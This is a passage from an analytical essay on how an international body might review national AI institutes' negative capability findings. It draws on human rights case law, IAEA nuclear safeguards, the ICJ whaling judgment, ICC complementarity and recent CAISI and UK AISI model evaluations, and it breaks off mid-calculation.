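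The judges found general agreement among states and specialist bodies that vaccination is one of the most successful and cost-effective health measures, but no agreement on policy, since some European states require vaccination and others only recommend it. They gave the Czech authorities a wide margin and said the issue was not whether a less prescriptive policy might have worked.

The Court therefore deferred to the Czech authorities mainly on whether vaccination should be compulsory. It could rely on decades of research from many countries showing that vaccines work, so it did not have to depend on a Czech laboratory's findings. A reviewer of one institute's tests on an unreleased model would have no such research to consult.

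Even here, the dissenting judge, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, thought the Court had too little expert evidence. He wanted the Court to look at each disease separately, including how it spreads, how well its vaccine works and how often the vaccine causes side effects. His objection applies well to AI, where "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities as different as hacking and biology.

### Climate targets and the choice of means

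On 9 April 2024, in a case brought by an association of older women, the Grand Chamber ruled that Switzerland had violated the Convention by doing too little about climate change. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* describes the case as the first in which an international court ruled against a state on human rights grounds for insufficient climate action.

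In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights gave states two different margins of appreciation. States have a reduced margin on whether to combat climate change and on setting the necessary targets, because the threat is grave and states broadly agree on the goal. They have a wide margin on the means, including which policies to adopt and how to fit them to their resources. One reason the Court gave for placing so much weight on climate protection was that emissions have global effects, unlike pollution that stays within a state's borders.

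To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court asks whether its authorities have had due regard to the need to:

- set a timeline for reaching carbon neutrality and a total carbon budget, or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions;
- set interim targets that could in principle meet the overall goal;
- provide evidence of whether they are meeting those targets;
- keep the targets up to date, using the best available evidence;
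- act in good time and consistently.

The Court considers all the factors together, so failing on one does not automatically put a state in breach. It also asks whether the public could see the relevant studies and express its views.

Switzerland did badly on this test by its own figures. In 2009 its government reported that industrialised countries needed to cut emissions by 25–40% between 1990 and 2020. Swiss law required a cut of only 20%, and emissions averaged about 11% below the 1990 level from 2013 to 2020. When the Court ruled, the country had no legal targets in force for 2025 to 2030.

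The women also cited several studies criticising Swiss policy, which the government called subjective. The Court did not decide who was right, because gaps in the law and the lack of a quantified emissions limit were enough to find a violation. Reviewers of a capability finding could often start the same way, by comparing an institute's conclusion with its own logs and test plan before trying to settle a dispute between experts. This would catch an institute that ignored its own results, but not one whose tests were too weak.

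The division between aims and means is harder to apply to AI because the choice of test method can determine the finding. An agreement could give institutes little room on whether to test a model and what the threshold means, and more room on how to test. But an institute that tests a model without web search, or runs only ten trials, could miss the ability the states agreed to look for. States could set a minimum for elicitation and leave institutes free to choose, for instance, their software and staff.

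### When a good process earns deference

A British law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. It prevented the campaign group Animal Defenders International from broadcasting an advertisement about the treatment of primates, and the group complained that the ban was too broad. In April 2013 the Grand Chamber upheld the ban by nine votes to eight.

The majority relied heavily on how the United Kingdom had reached its decision. Parliament had examined the ban in detail, with advice from specialist bodies, and British courts had then considered whether it was compatible with free expression. The Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights summarises the principle in its evaluation of Protocol 15, stating that the quality of such parliamentary and judicial review is particularly important to the margin (CDDH, 2025). The Court asked whether Parliament had acted within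 its margin when it struck the balance, rather than whether it could have achieved its aim by other means.

The Court had taken a similar approach to national judges in two 2012 cases about press reports on celebrities, *Axel Springer* and *Von Hannover (No. 2)*. If national courts have weighed the competing rights by the criteria in the Court's case law, the Court needs "strong reasons" to replace their view with its own.

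A careful process does not guarantee that the state will win, as two cases against Denmark show. Madsen (2025) discusses both in *Report on the European Court of Human Rights' use of the principle*, a study the CDDH commissioned for its evaluation. *M.A. v Denmark* (2021) was about a law that made some refugees wait three years before they could apply to bring over their spouses. Madsen considers the judgment the clearest statement of how the Court reviews a legislature's decision-making, yet Denmark lost because the judges thought the wait did not strike a fair balance. In *Savran v Denmark*, later that year, Denmark lost because its courts had not looked thoroughly enough at how a man's circumstances had changed since the decision to expel him. A capability finding can similarly go out of date if better tools appear after the institute has finished its tests.

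The Court sometimes examines the substance of a case even after a thorough national review. *Humpert and Others v Germany* (2023) concerned a ban on strikes by civil servants, which Germany's constitutional court had already examined extensively. According to the CDDH, the Strasbourg judges still assessed for themselves whether the measures as a whole were proportionate. They found no violation.

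Process-based review is well suited to decisions about values. When a parliament hears all sides and chooses between free speech and fair elections, the debate is part of what makes the choice legitimate. In a capability finding, the process matters because it makes an accurate answer more likely, though not certain. A review body could borrow the "strong reasons" rule, but it would have to count new evidence about the model as a strong reason. If another institute gets the same model to complete the dangerous task, the review body should not defer to the first institute's finding, however well documented it is.

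### Whether Protocol 15 changed outcomes

Some governments wanted the Court to defer more. At the time of a 2012 conference in Brighton, David Cameron, then the British prime minister, said that the Court should take more account of the margin of appreciation so that national authorities could reach their own conclusions. The conference led to the Council of Europe's *Protocol Amending Convention Protection Human Rights Fundamental Freedoms*, usually called Protocol 15, which came into force on 1 August 2021. It added a sentence to the Convention's preamble saying that states have the primary responsibility for securing rights and "enjoy a margin of appreciation", subject to the Court's supervision. Lawyers call this primary role for states the principle of subsidiarity.

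Madsen searched for these terms in 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024 and found at least one of them in 3,776. The share of judgments that used them rose from about 2010, peaked around 2014 and 2015 and fell after 2020, so it was already falling when the Protocol came into force. The Court cited the new sentence in 15 of the 3,706 judgments it delivered between August 2021 and mid-September 2024, while applicants and governments relied on it once each.

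Madsen also used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify who was speaking in more than 11,000 passages, and checked about 5% of the cases by hand. The Court used the terms more than governments or applicants did, and in roughly half the relevant judgments only the Court used them.

Madsen suggests that the Court had already absorbed the change during the years of political debate, and that judges may now apply subsidiarity without saying so explicitly. This is hard to test by counting words, because a fall in mentions could also mean that the Court defers less. The CDDH acknowledges that its analysis measures how visible the terms are, not how much the Court defers.

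Molbæk-Steensig examined outcomes in 21,954 judgments from 1960 to 2019. The Court found a violation in 80% of its decisions on individual complaints when the judgment did not mention the margin, and in 56% when it did. Molbæk-Steensig nevertheless concludes that states are no more likely to win cases that mention the margin. One of Molbæk-Steensig's reasons is that mentions explain only about 4% of the variation in results.

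The study's own figures do not support that conclusion. The 4% means that many other things also affect who wins, and a large difference in states' chances can exist alongside it. In the simplest model, the average share of decisions in the state's favour was about 23 percentage points higher when the judgment mentioned the margin. The gap shrinks when the model also takes account of how difficult or important the case was, but it does not disappear:

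| What else the model takes into account | Extra share of decisions for the state when the judgment mentions the margin |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.9 points |
| Whether the Grand Chamber or its predecessor heard the case | 20.6 points |
| Whether any judge wrote a separate opinion | 16.7 points |
| The importance level the Court gave the case | 12.0 points |

Molbæk-Steensig argues more convincingly that the Court tends to mention the margin in "hard cases", which its earlier rulings do not settle, and that states win more of those cases anyway. The last row fits this explanation, since importance level accounts for nearly half of the gap. The rest could reflect real deference, or differences between cases that importance level does not capture. Judges might also mention the margin to justify a result they reached for other reasons.

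None of this evidence tests the effect of Protocol 15, because the data on outcomes end in 2019 and the reports for the Council of Europe rely on word counts. A proper test would compare similar complaints from before and after the protocol entered into force in August 2021. It would also have to include applications rejected at an early stage, since any increase in deference could have occurred there. According to Molbæk-Steensig, the Court rejects more than 90% of applications at that stage, often with little or no explanation, and does not publish most of those decisions.

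There is no good evidence yet on whether the Protocol changed outcomes. The sentence it added does not specify how wide the margin should be or what a state must do to earn it. An AI agreement whose preamble instructed a review body to "respect national findings" would have the same gap.

### Is the doctrine too vague?

Critics have complained for decades that the margin's width is unpredictable. Lord Lester, a British human rights lawyer, called the doctrine "as slippery and elusive as an eel". In Molbæk-Steensig's 202 cases, about two-thirds of the mentions of the margin did not specify whether it was wide or narrow, and only about 3% described it as narrow. In *Hatton*, two formations of the court considered largely the same facts within two years and reached opposite results, mainly because they disagreed about how much research the government should have done.

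A more serious criticism is that the margin can excuse weak review. The legal scholar Jan Kratochvíl called it a "convenient way to dispose of cases", since a court can say that a matter falls within the margin without explaining why the state's reasons are good enough. Legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti objected that the margin conflicts with the idea that human rights are universal.

Defenders see the margin as a natural result of dividing work between national authorities and an international court. They regard its use as complex but not arbitrary. When the Court refers to a margin without calling it wide or narrow, some judges take it to mean a medium one. A fixed rule would also work badly for the Court, because its cases range from family visits in prison to national climate policy.

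In most of the 202 cases, the Court connected the margin to an argument, which gives the defenders some support on the question of weak review. In 14 cases the Court mentioned the margin without using it in its reasoning, and in another 22 only a party, an intervening state or an individual judge raised it. These figures do not show that the arguments were good, and they do little to answer the complaint about predictability.

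The margin's vagueness also makes it easier for governments to press for more deference. Denmark's justice minister said in 2018 that a new political declaration on the Court, which called for more use of the margin, would let the country expel more foreign criminals. According to *Submission to the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH)* (2026), the Council of Europe asked the CDDH in December 2025 to prepare material for another declaration, which would cover irregular migration. States with large AI companies could put similar pressure on a review body whose standard was equally vague.

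### What carries over to capability findings

The Court defers mainly because of local knowledge and democratic choice, and both reasons are weaker for a frontier model. An institute may know more about a model than a review body does, but usually because the developer gave it access and it has run the tests. A judge's feel for a country's morals, by contrast, comes from living there. An institute can share its logs and the developer can give other testers access, so an agreement that guaranteed both would remove much of the reason to defer.

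Democratic choice matters because voters can remove a government that gets the balance wrong. People abroad cannot, although a dangerous model may harm them just as much. The Court struggled with the same problem in a case it decided on the day of the Swiss ruling, which young people in Portugal had brought against their own country and 32 others. It ruled the complaint inadmissible, as Seghers (2024) notes in *Scientific complexity and judicial legitimacy*. The judges held that the applicants were outside the jurisdiction of the 32 other states, even though those states' emissions affected them. An AI agreement that let only people or companies in the developer's country challenge a finding would exclude many of those at risk, so other states need the right to bring a case.

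The two kinds of review also differ in timing. The Court normally examines a violation after it has happened and accepts complaints about future harm only in "highly exceptional circumstances". It ruled on the 1993 Heathrow scheme ten years after the scheme began. A review of a negative capability finding is useful mainly before anyone has come to harm, when reviewers have only test results and predictions.

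The argument from democratic choice carries over when a state wants to be stricter than the agreement requires. The Convention sets a minimum, and states may protect rights more strongly. An AI agreement could likewise let a government halt a model on its own territory before the model reached the agreed threshold, since the burden would fall mostly on that country's own developers and users. But a government that cleared a model above the threshold would be accepting a risk on behalf of people in other countries, who had no vote there.

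## Other models: nuclear safeguards, the whaling case and the International Criminal Court

WTO panels and the European Court of Human Rights respond to complaints and rely mainly on evidence gathered by others. Nuclear inspectors visit without waiting for a complaint and take their own measurements. In a case about whaling, the International Court of Justice tested a state's research programme against the programme's own aims. The International Criminal Court leaves cases to national authorities unless they are acting in bad faith or are unable to handle them.

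### How inspectors check a country's nuclear accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. It negotiates agreements with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, using the template in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153.

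Under paragraph 7, each state must run its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the agency verifies the system's findings, partly by independent measurement. Paragraph 31 tells the agency to make full use of the national system and to avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. Inspectors therefore start from the state's records but do not have to accept them. They can measure the material themselves, obtain duplicate samples and check that the plant's instruments are calibrated.

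A state with a good national system gets fewer inspections, but the agency does not automatically accept its figures. Paragraph 81 lists what the agency considers when it decides how often and how intensively to inspect, including how promptly the state reports, whether its reports match the agency's measurements, and how independent nuclear plant operators are of the national accounting system. An AI agreement could copy this by having the review body repeat more of an institute's tests if the institute relied heavily on the developer's staff.

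Routine inspections also have a limit, even for a state with poor records. For a reactor, it is a sixth of a "man-year", or 50 inspector-days, per year. If the agency needs more, it can propose a special inspection, but it must first consult the state and needs its agreement for access to additional places. In urgent cases, the agency's governing board can call on the state to act without delay, even while a dispute is unresolved.

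### Balancing the books

The basic check is a subtraction, which inspectors carry out separately for each defined area of a plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted For* gives the formula, which in words is:

Material unaccounted for = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 280 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If a stocktake finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

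How worrying that is depends on the form of the plutonium. If it is in separate items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, the difference should be zero and someone has to explain any gap. If the plant handles it as powder or liquid, some difference is normal because measurements are imprecise. A 3 kg gap would be unremarkable if the standard error were 2 kg, but very hard to put down to chance if it were 0.5 kg, because the gap would then be six standard errors. A plant ten times larger than the one with the 2 kg standard error, with the same relative precision, might have a standard error of 20 kg, which is more than enough for a bomb. The agency therefore also uses seals and surveillance, and it must state the limits of accuracy whenever it reports an amount unaccounted for.

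Under paragraph 19, the board can report a matter to the UN Security Council if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It doesn't have to find that the state diverted anything. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to provide reassurance, and the state cannot take the board's finding to arbitration.

This may be the most useful part of the system for negative capability findings. Under a similar rule, the review body could act if the evidence was too weak to show that the model was below the threshold. A government could not defend its finding merely by pointing out that nobody had proved the model dangerous.

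### Why there is no balance sheet for capability

The subtraction works because plutonium that leaves one place has to end up somewhere else. A capability test has no conserved quantity like this, which is the biggest obstacle to using nuclear safeguards as a template for AI. An AI model can become more capable when someone writes a better prompt or connects it to a new tool, even if no physical material enters the site. A reviewer has no opening balance from which to calculate the expected score, so the records show no discrepancy when testers miss an ability.

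The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. It considers computing power more promising because chips are physical and people can measure what they do. Inspectors could compare the chip-hours available in a data centre with the hours its owner reported, and ask about any missing hours. This might reveal a secret training run, but it would not show what the resulting model could do.

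A reviewer could still compare the number of test runs started with the number reported. Suppose the server logs show that an institute started 400 runs, but its report accounts for only 380. Runs can be counted exactly, like fuel rods, so the two numbers should match. The missing 20 may have crashed, or they may have been successes that someone deliberately left out.

That check would catch an institute that hid results, but not one that used weak elicitation, because the logs include only runs that someone attempted. Random sampling of tests has the same limitation. A reviewer who repeats some of an institute's tests learns whether the institute scored them correctly, but not what testers with better tools would have found. Sampling is more informative for containers, because measuring some of them tells an inspector something about those left unopened.

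### How sample sizes decided the whaling case

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but its treaty still lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for two programmes in the Antarctic. The second, JARPA II, began in 2005, and its aims included monitoring the ecosystem and modelling competition between whale species. Its annual targets were 850 minke whales (plus or minus 10%), 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued Japan in 2010, arguing that the research was a disguise for commercial whaling.

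*Whaling in the Antarctic*, the International Court of Justice's 2014 judgment, begins its analysis with how closely the judges should review Japan's decision. Japan had argued that they should ask only whether the decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or in bad faith. Late in the hearings, Japan accepted a test of objective reasonableness, which it described in the words of the WTO test.

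The judges asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They declined to decide whether the aims were important or whether the programme was the best way to achieve them. But they said that the exception could not depend on Japan's view of its whaling alone, and they expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits.

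The judges accepted that Japan's programme could broadly count as scientific research, and that killing whales was not unreasonable in itself because researchers could get some of the data only from internal organs. But they ruled against Japan because of the number of whales involved.

Japan's researchers had calculated how many minke whales they would need to detect a fall in the pregnancy rate among mature females. These are their figures for a starting rate of 90%:

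| Rate of decline to detect | Whales needed each year in a 6-year study | Whales needed each year in a 12-year study |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |

To detect a 1.5% decline, the six-year study would kill 3,978 whales in total and the 12-year study 1,044. Australia did not dispute the equation but argued that Japan had first decided to catch about 850 whales and then chosen inputs that produced that number.

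The judges said they were in no position to decide whether one input was scientifically better than another. They looked at whether Japan had explained its choices and whether those choices fitted together, and they found several problems:

- **Study periods:** Japan used six years for minke whales and 12 for the other two species, although it wanted to model competition among all three and planned to review the programme every six years. It gave different reasons for the six-year period during the case, and its own expert called the period "arbitrary".
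- **Samples too small for their purpose:** Japan's plan called for at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to detect a particular change in the age at which they matured. The target for each species was 50.
- **Catches far below target:** in the first seven seasons Japan killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, and its minke catch averaged about 450 a year. It changed neither its aims nor its targets. When it told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful results, it weakened its own case for needing 850.
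- **Alternatives:** the judges saw no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods could reduce the number of whales it killed.

By twelve votes to four, the court held that the permits did not fall within the exception and ordered Japan to revoke them. Payne (2014) points out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling still allowed Japan to hunt whales within the treaty's terms.

A reviewer could use the same approach on a capability finding. If an institute's own test plan calls for 59 trials and it runs only ten, it has the same problem as Japan did with its 50 fin whales, and the reviewer can see this without being an expert on biological weapons.

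### Criticisms of the whaling test

It is unclear how far the test applies beyond this case. Suresh (2023), in *Re-Calibrating the Standard of Review of Scientific Evidence in WTO Dispute Settlement*, notes that both sides had agreed to a standard of reasonableness, which the court never defined. Suresh also cites Judge Owada, who dissented because he thought the majority had promised to review reasonableness and then made a scientific assessment it was not qualified to make.

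Owada's objection is weak on the fin whales and humpbacks, since the majority took the figure of 131 from Japan's own plan. It is stronger on the minke whales, where the majority wanted evidence showing why a sample of 850 was reasonable compared with much smaller lethal samples. That comparison is hard to make without some view of how much statistical accuracy the research needed.

For AI, the more serious problem is that the state chooses the aims against which the court judges it. Japan lost partly because its stated aims were ambitious. An institute could avoid this by setting a modest aim, such as measuring how well a model answers 50 questions about virology. It could then do that flawlessly and report that the model was below the threshold. The court's test would work better if the states wrote the aim into their agreement, for instance by requiring institutes to find out what a model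 can do with the tools a real attacker would have.

### When national authorities are "unwilling or unable"

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. Article 17 of its *Rome Statute* (1998) gives priority to national authorities. The ICC must turn a case away if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.

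Article 17 also covers a state that has investigated someone and decided not to prosecute. That decision stands unless it resulted from the state's unwillingness or inability to prosecute. This is the closest parallel to a negative capability finding, in which a national authority has investigated a danger and concluded that it needs no further action.

Under the article, signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. A state is unable to act if, for example, its justice system has collapsed and it cannot get hold of the accused or the evidence. The ICC therefore defers to a state's proceedings unless the state is shown to be acting in bad faith or unable to act. Its judges do not ask whether they would have reached the same decision as the national prosecutor. But this deference does not extend to a state that never opened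 an investigation.

In an AI agreement, an institute would be unwilling if its government had told it to clear a national company's model, or if it kept postponing the tests until the model was on sale. It would be unable if it had no staff with clearance to test the model's biological weapons capabilities, or if the developer refused to let it test the final version. Staff lists and correspondence would often be enough to show this kind of inability. The drafters would need their own definition of inability, because an institute can be unable to test for one dangerous capability even when no national institutions have collapsed.

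This rule would also protect the mistakes of honest and competent institutes, such as a false negative caused by weak elicitation. Criminal law has good reason to accept some errors of this sort, because it is unfair to try a person repeatedly for the same conduct, but nobody has a comparable interest in preventing a second test of a model.

The rule could also discourage complaints, because a government that wanted to challenge a finding would have to accuse another government's institute of bad faith or incompetence. It might be willing to say that an ally's testers should have given the model web search, but not that they were covering something up.

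### The three designs compared

| | Nuclear safeguards | Whaling judgment | Article 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers scrutiny | Nothing in particular; inspections are routine | Another state sues | A case reaches the ICC, and its judges must decide whether national proceedings are genuine |
| Who gathers the evidence | The state, and then the agency's own inspectors | The opposing states and their experts | National investigators, or the ICC's prosecutor if the court takes the case |
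| What the state must show | Accounts that match the agency's measurements, within the margin of error | An objective basis for the programme's design and scale | A genuine investigation or prosecution |

The differences matter most when an institute makes a mistake. Suppose its staff test a model in good faith but without web search, see no successes and report that it is below the threshold. Under a rule like Article 17, the finding would stand. Inspectors who repeated the tests would probably get the same scores, so they would find the error only if they added web search. A reviewer using the whaling test would object if the agreement or the institute's own plan required web search, but might otherwise see nothing unreasonable.

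Now suppose a minister ordered the staff to leave out three successful runs. Inspectors could find the gap by comparing the logs with the report, even if they did not know about the order. A reviewer using the whaling test might notice that the number of runs differed from the plan. Under Article 17, the order would be strong evidence of unwillingness, but someone would first have to discover it.

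Of the three designs, only nuclear safeguards include checks that happen whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The whaling treaty had a scientific committee that reviewed research plans in advance, but it could not block them. Sixty-three of its participants refused to take part in the 2005 review of JARPA II because the committee had not finished reviewing the previous programme, and Japan went ahead anyway. Australia did not sue until 2010, and by the time the court ruled in 2014, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II.

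Australia knew about the whaling because Japan had submitted its research plan and reported its permits. But an institute may test an unreleased model in secret, and foreign governments cannot challenge a finding they don't know about. A review body that waited for complaints could miss some of the findings that most needed checking. It could reduce that risk by requiring institutes to report every finding and checking a random sample of them.

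## Choosing how much to defer

A review body that rechecked every finding from scratch would repeat a lot of good work, and one that accepted every finding would be pointless. Scholars of trade and human rights law have argued for decades about how much a reviewer should defer. Much of the case for deference in trade law assumes that a mistaken judgement of risk mostly affects the country that made it, which is not true when an institute clears a dangerous AI model, because the harm can reach other countries.

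### Why a reviewer might defer

Guzman treats the choice as a trade-off between neutrality and expertise. A WTO panel has no stake in the result, but a government has more time, staff and data. He would have panels decide afresh questions of law and facts that anyone can verify, such as whether imports rose. He would leave states "almost complete discretion" on scientific evidence. He cites Theofanis Christoforou, who argued that panels of laypeople lack the scientific knowledge to judge between competing views.

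An AI institute can have the same advantage. Its staff may have spent weeks with a model and know which failures came from a broken tool and which from a lack of ability. They may also have seen a version that outsiders cannot use. In July 2026 the American institute, CAISI, and its British counterpart, UK AISI, compared a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, with American ones. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A foreign reviewer with only the public versions could not have repeated those tests.

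Access matters less for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI downloaded one such Chinese model and ran it on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). A well-funded reviewer could do the same.

Another reason to defer is that some test tasks need to stay secret. High scores mean little if developers could have trained on the tasks. For example, CAISI keeps the tasks private in PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. Tasks about biological weapons could also help an attacker if they leaked. A reviewer who accepts the institute's description of such tasks avoids both risks, but cannot tell whether the tasks are any good.

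Finally, states may have consented only to limited supervision. *Affording States a Margin of Appreciation* describes a 2014 case in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Netherlands should not have refused a residence permit to a Surinamese mother. Three of the 17 judges dissented, complaining that the Court could seem to be acting as a "first-instance immigration court". A government that had agreed to occasional review of its institute might make the same complaint about a body that retested every model.

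Rejecting total deference also carries a political risk. *Between Intensive Care and the Crematorium* (Cai, 2007) argues that total deference cannot work at the WTO, but concedes that rejecting it might weaken large economies' support for the organisation. This should worry anyone drafting an AI agreement, given that the United States and China have not signed even the Call for Control. But the need for states' consent is mainly a reason to settle the standard of review in advance. States can consent to strict review, as they did when they accepted nuclear inspectors.

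### Why deference is risky

Hoekman and Trachtman's analysis of food safety law shows why cross-border harm matters when choosing how much to defer. They see the main purpose of a food safety rule as protecting people, animals and crops in the importing country. If that country's government misjudges the danger, the health consequences fall mostly on its own population, which is a good reason to let it decide.

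A dangerous AI model can cause harm far from the country that cleared it, most clearly when its weights are open. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy such a model, remove its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor them, and that the developer cannot take it back. If a country wrongly found that a model was below a capability threshold and this led to an open-weight release, the mistake could not be undone and would affect countries that had no part in the decision.

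Governments also want their own developers to succeed. After Kimi K3 beat American systems on several benchmarks, David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States risked losing the AI race to China. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he presented light regulation as essential to keeping America's lead. A government that sees AI as a race has a reason to hope that its institute will clear domestic models, though nothing here suggests that anyone changed a test result.

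Institutes also differ in competence and independence, and a single institute can change quickly. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Khanna (2026), a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, noted in a letter to the commerce secretary that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Between the two departures, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources in the *Wall Street Journal*. Concern came from both parties, and a letter published by the office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, urged the government to let CAISI publish its research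 where possible.

CAISI still produced detailed reports on two Chinese models that July, so the turmoil did not end its technical work. But a reviewer might want to look more closely at its findings for a while, which total deference would not allow.

Cai objects to total deference on more general grounds. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, American courts accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Cai argues that the main justifications for *Chevron*, including efficiency, coordination and democracy, fail at the WTO. The point about democracy also applies to AI, since people abroad have no vote over a national institute.

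### Too much risk or too little

In WTO food disputes, such as those over beef and apples, the complaining country usually argues that another state overestimated a risk. A panel that defers lets that state keep its restrictions. If the state was wrong, the main harm is lost trade.

In a dispute over a negative capability finding, the complaint is instead that the institute found too little risk. If the review body defers to the finding, the developer can continue, and if the institute was wrong, the model could enable an attack. Under the WTO's test, "respectable scientific evidence" is enough to keep a food product off the market. If states copied that test word for word for AI, it could have the reverse effect, because the same standard of evidence would be enough to keep a dangerous model on the market.

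Guzman's own reasoning supports treating the two differently. He recommends deference on science because he thinks strict review would do little to stop states from using health rules as disguised protectionism, and panels would be likely to misjudge the science or a population's attitude to risk. In a dispute over a negative finding, deferring is much more dangerous, because people in other countries could die. Reviewing is less dangerous, because the states have already agreed on the acceptable risk and a model's abilities do not depend on local attitudes.

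Guzman also accepts that closer review of science would be defensible if panels could evaluate the evidence accurately and did not need to know a state's priorities. Trade panels rarely meet the first condition. A review body with its own evaluators might meet it, at least for models it could test.

Caution can also do harm abroad. UK AISI points out that closed models' lead gives cyber defenders with access to them time to prepare before similar abilities spread. A needless halt could deprive hospitals and banks in other countries of that time. A reviewer therefore has to weigh the risk of halting needlessly against the risk of failing to halt when necessary.

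### Findings against a state's own interest

A finding is more believable if the government that issued it would have preferred the opposite result. Common-law courts use similar reasoning when they admit certain statements that people made against their own interest. Applied to capability findings, it gives four cases:

| | The institute finds that the model crossed | The institute finds that it did not |
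|---|---|---|
| The state's own model | The finding hurts a domestic developer. Defer most. | The finding helps a domestic developer. Defer least. |
| A foreign model | The finding may hold back a rival. Check the evidence closely. | The state gives up a reason to restrict a rival. Defer more on its honesty, but check whether the tests were strong enough. |

The argument is strongest for the state's own models. Suppose an institute's tests detect 70% of crossings, but political pressure hides two in seven of those detections, so that only 50% of crossings lead to a positive finding. The pressure would make negative findings less reliable, but the positive findings still reported would be at least as reliable as before.

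But people within a country have different interests. A government that dislikes a domestic company might welcome a positive finding about it. Transformer says people attributed Burns's removal partly to the Trump administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, where he used to work. If an institute under that government found that an Anthropic model had crossed a threshold, a reviewer could not assume that the finding went against the government's wishes. The reviewer would have to ask which officials could influence the institute and what they wanted.

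An unwelcome result is also not evidence that the institute tested the model skillfully. If its staff did not know how to elicit a foreign model's full capabilities, the institute could honestly report that the model is safe when it is not.

Governments may also publish selectively. If a government can stop its institute from publishing, outsiders see only the findings it was willing to release. When no positive results about domestic models appear, there may have been none, or they may have been withheld. The argument from interest therefore works only if institutes have to report every finding to the review body.

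### American evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models are the best available material for testing the second row of the table. They compare models with one another rather than against an agreed threshold, so they are not full capability findings.

Whatever CAISI finds about a Chinese model will suit some politicians in Washington. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying it clearly showed that "American AI dominates". A finding that a foreign model is weak can help to sell American ones, so it does not necessarily go against the government's interest. Other politicians have reasons to want the opposite finding. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment,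 warned that their risks were growing and recommended building an American alternative.

The table is therefore little help with foreign models, and a reviewer has to look at the methods. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own data suggested about two. The gap depended largely on the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On the private PortBench, they scored 44% and 60%.

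DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests on which its model did well, or the model may have learned the public questions during training. CAISI's tests may also happen to suit American models. To guard against bias, CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and used the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. But DeepSeek cannot check PortBench because the tasks are private, and a reviewer would need access to them to determine which explanation is right.

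CAISI has also published results that were awkward for American companies. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

UK AISI's separate tests are further evidence against crude bias. CAISI put GLM-5.2's cyber ability close to that of Claude Opus 4.6. UK AISI reached the same conclusion on its narrow cyber tasks, but found that the model was closer to the older Claude Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Britain is a US ally with close ties to CAISI, so similar results from a country with weaker ties would be stronger evidence.

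The evaluation of Kimi K3 shows why a reviewer should not defer to a headline finding. UK AISI and CAISI reported that the model performed "significantly below" the most capable recent models. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had been given access to a network.

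This evidence would support a negative finding if a treaty's threshold were "matches the best models at hacking", but it would point to a crossing if the threshold were "can complete an attack on a small network without human help". The crossing would still be open to dispute, because the simulated network had no active defenders and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But a finding that the model was "below the frontier" would not settle whether it had crossed the second threshold.

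### When one negative finding is not enough

A negative finding always leaves some chance that the model crossed, and a reviewer has to decide whether that chance is small enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that:

- experts put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 20% before testing (P);
- the institute detects 70% of crossings (D);
- it correctly clears 95% of models that have not crossed (C).

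The chance that the model crossed despite a negative finding is:

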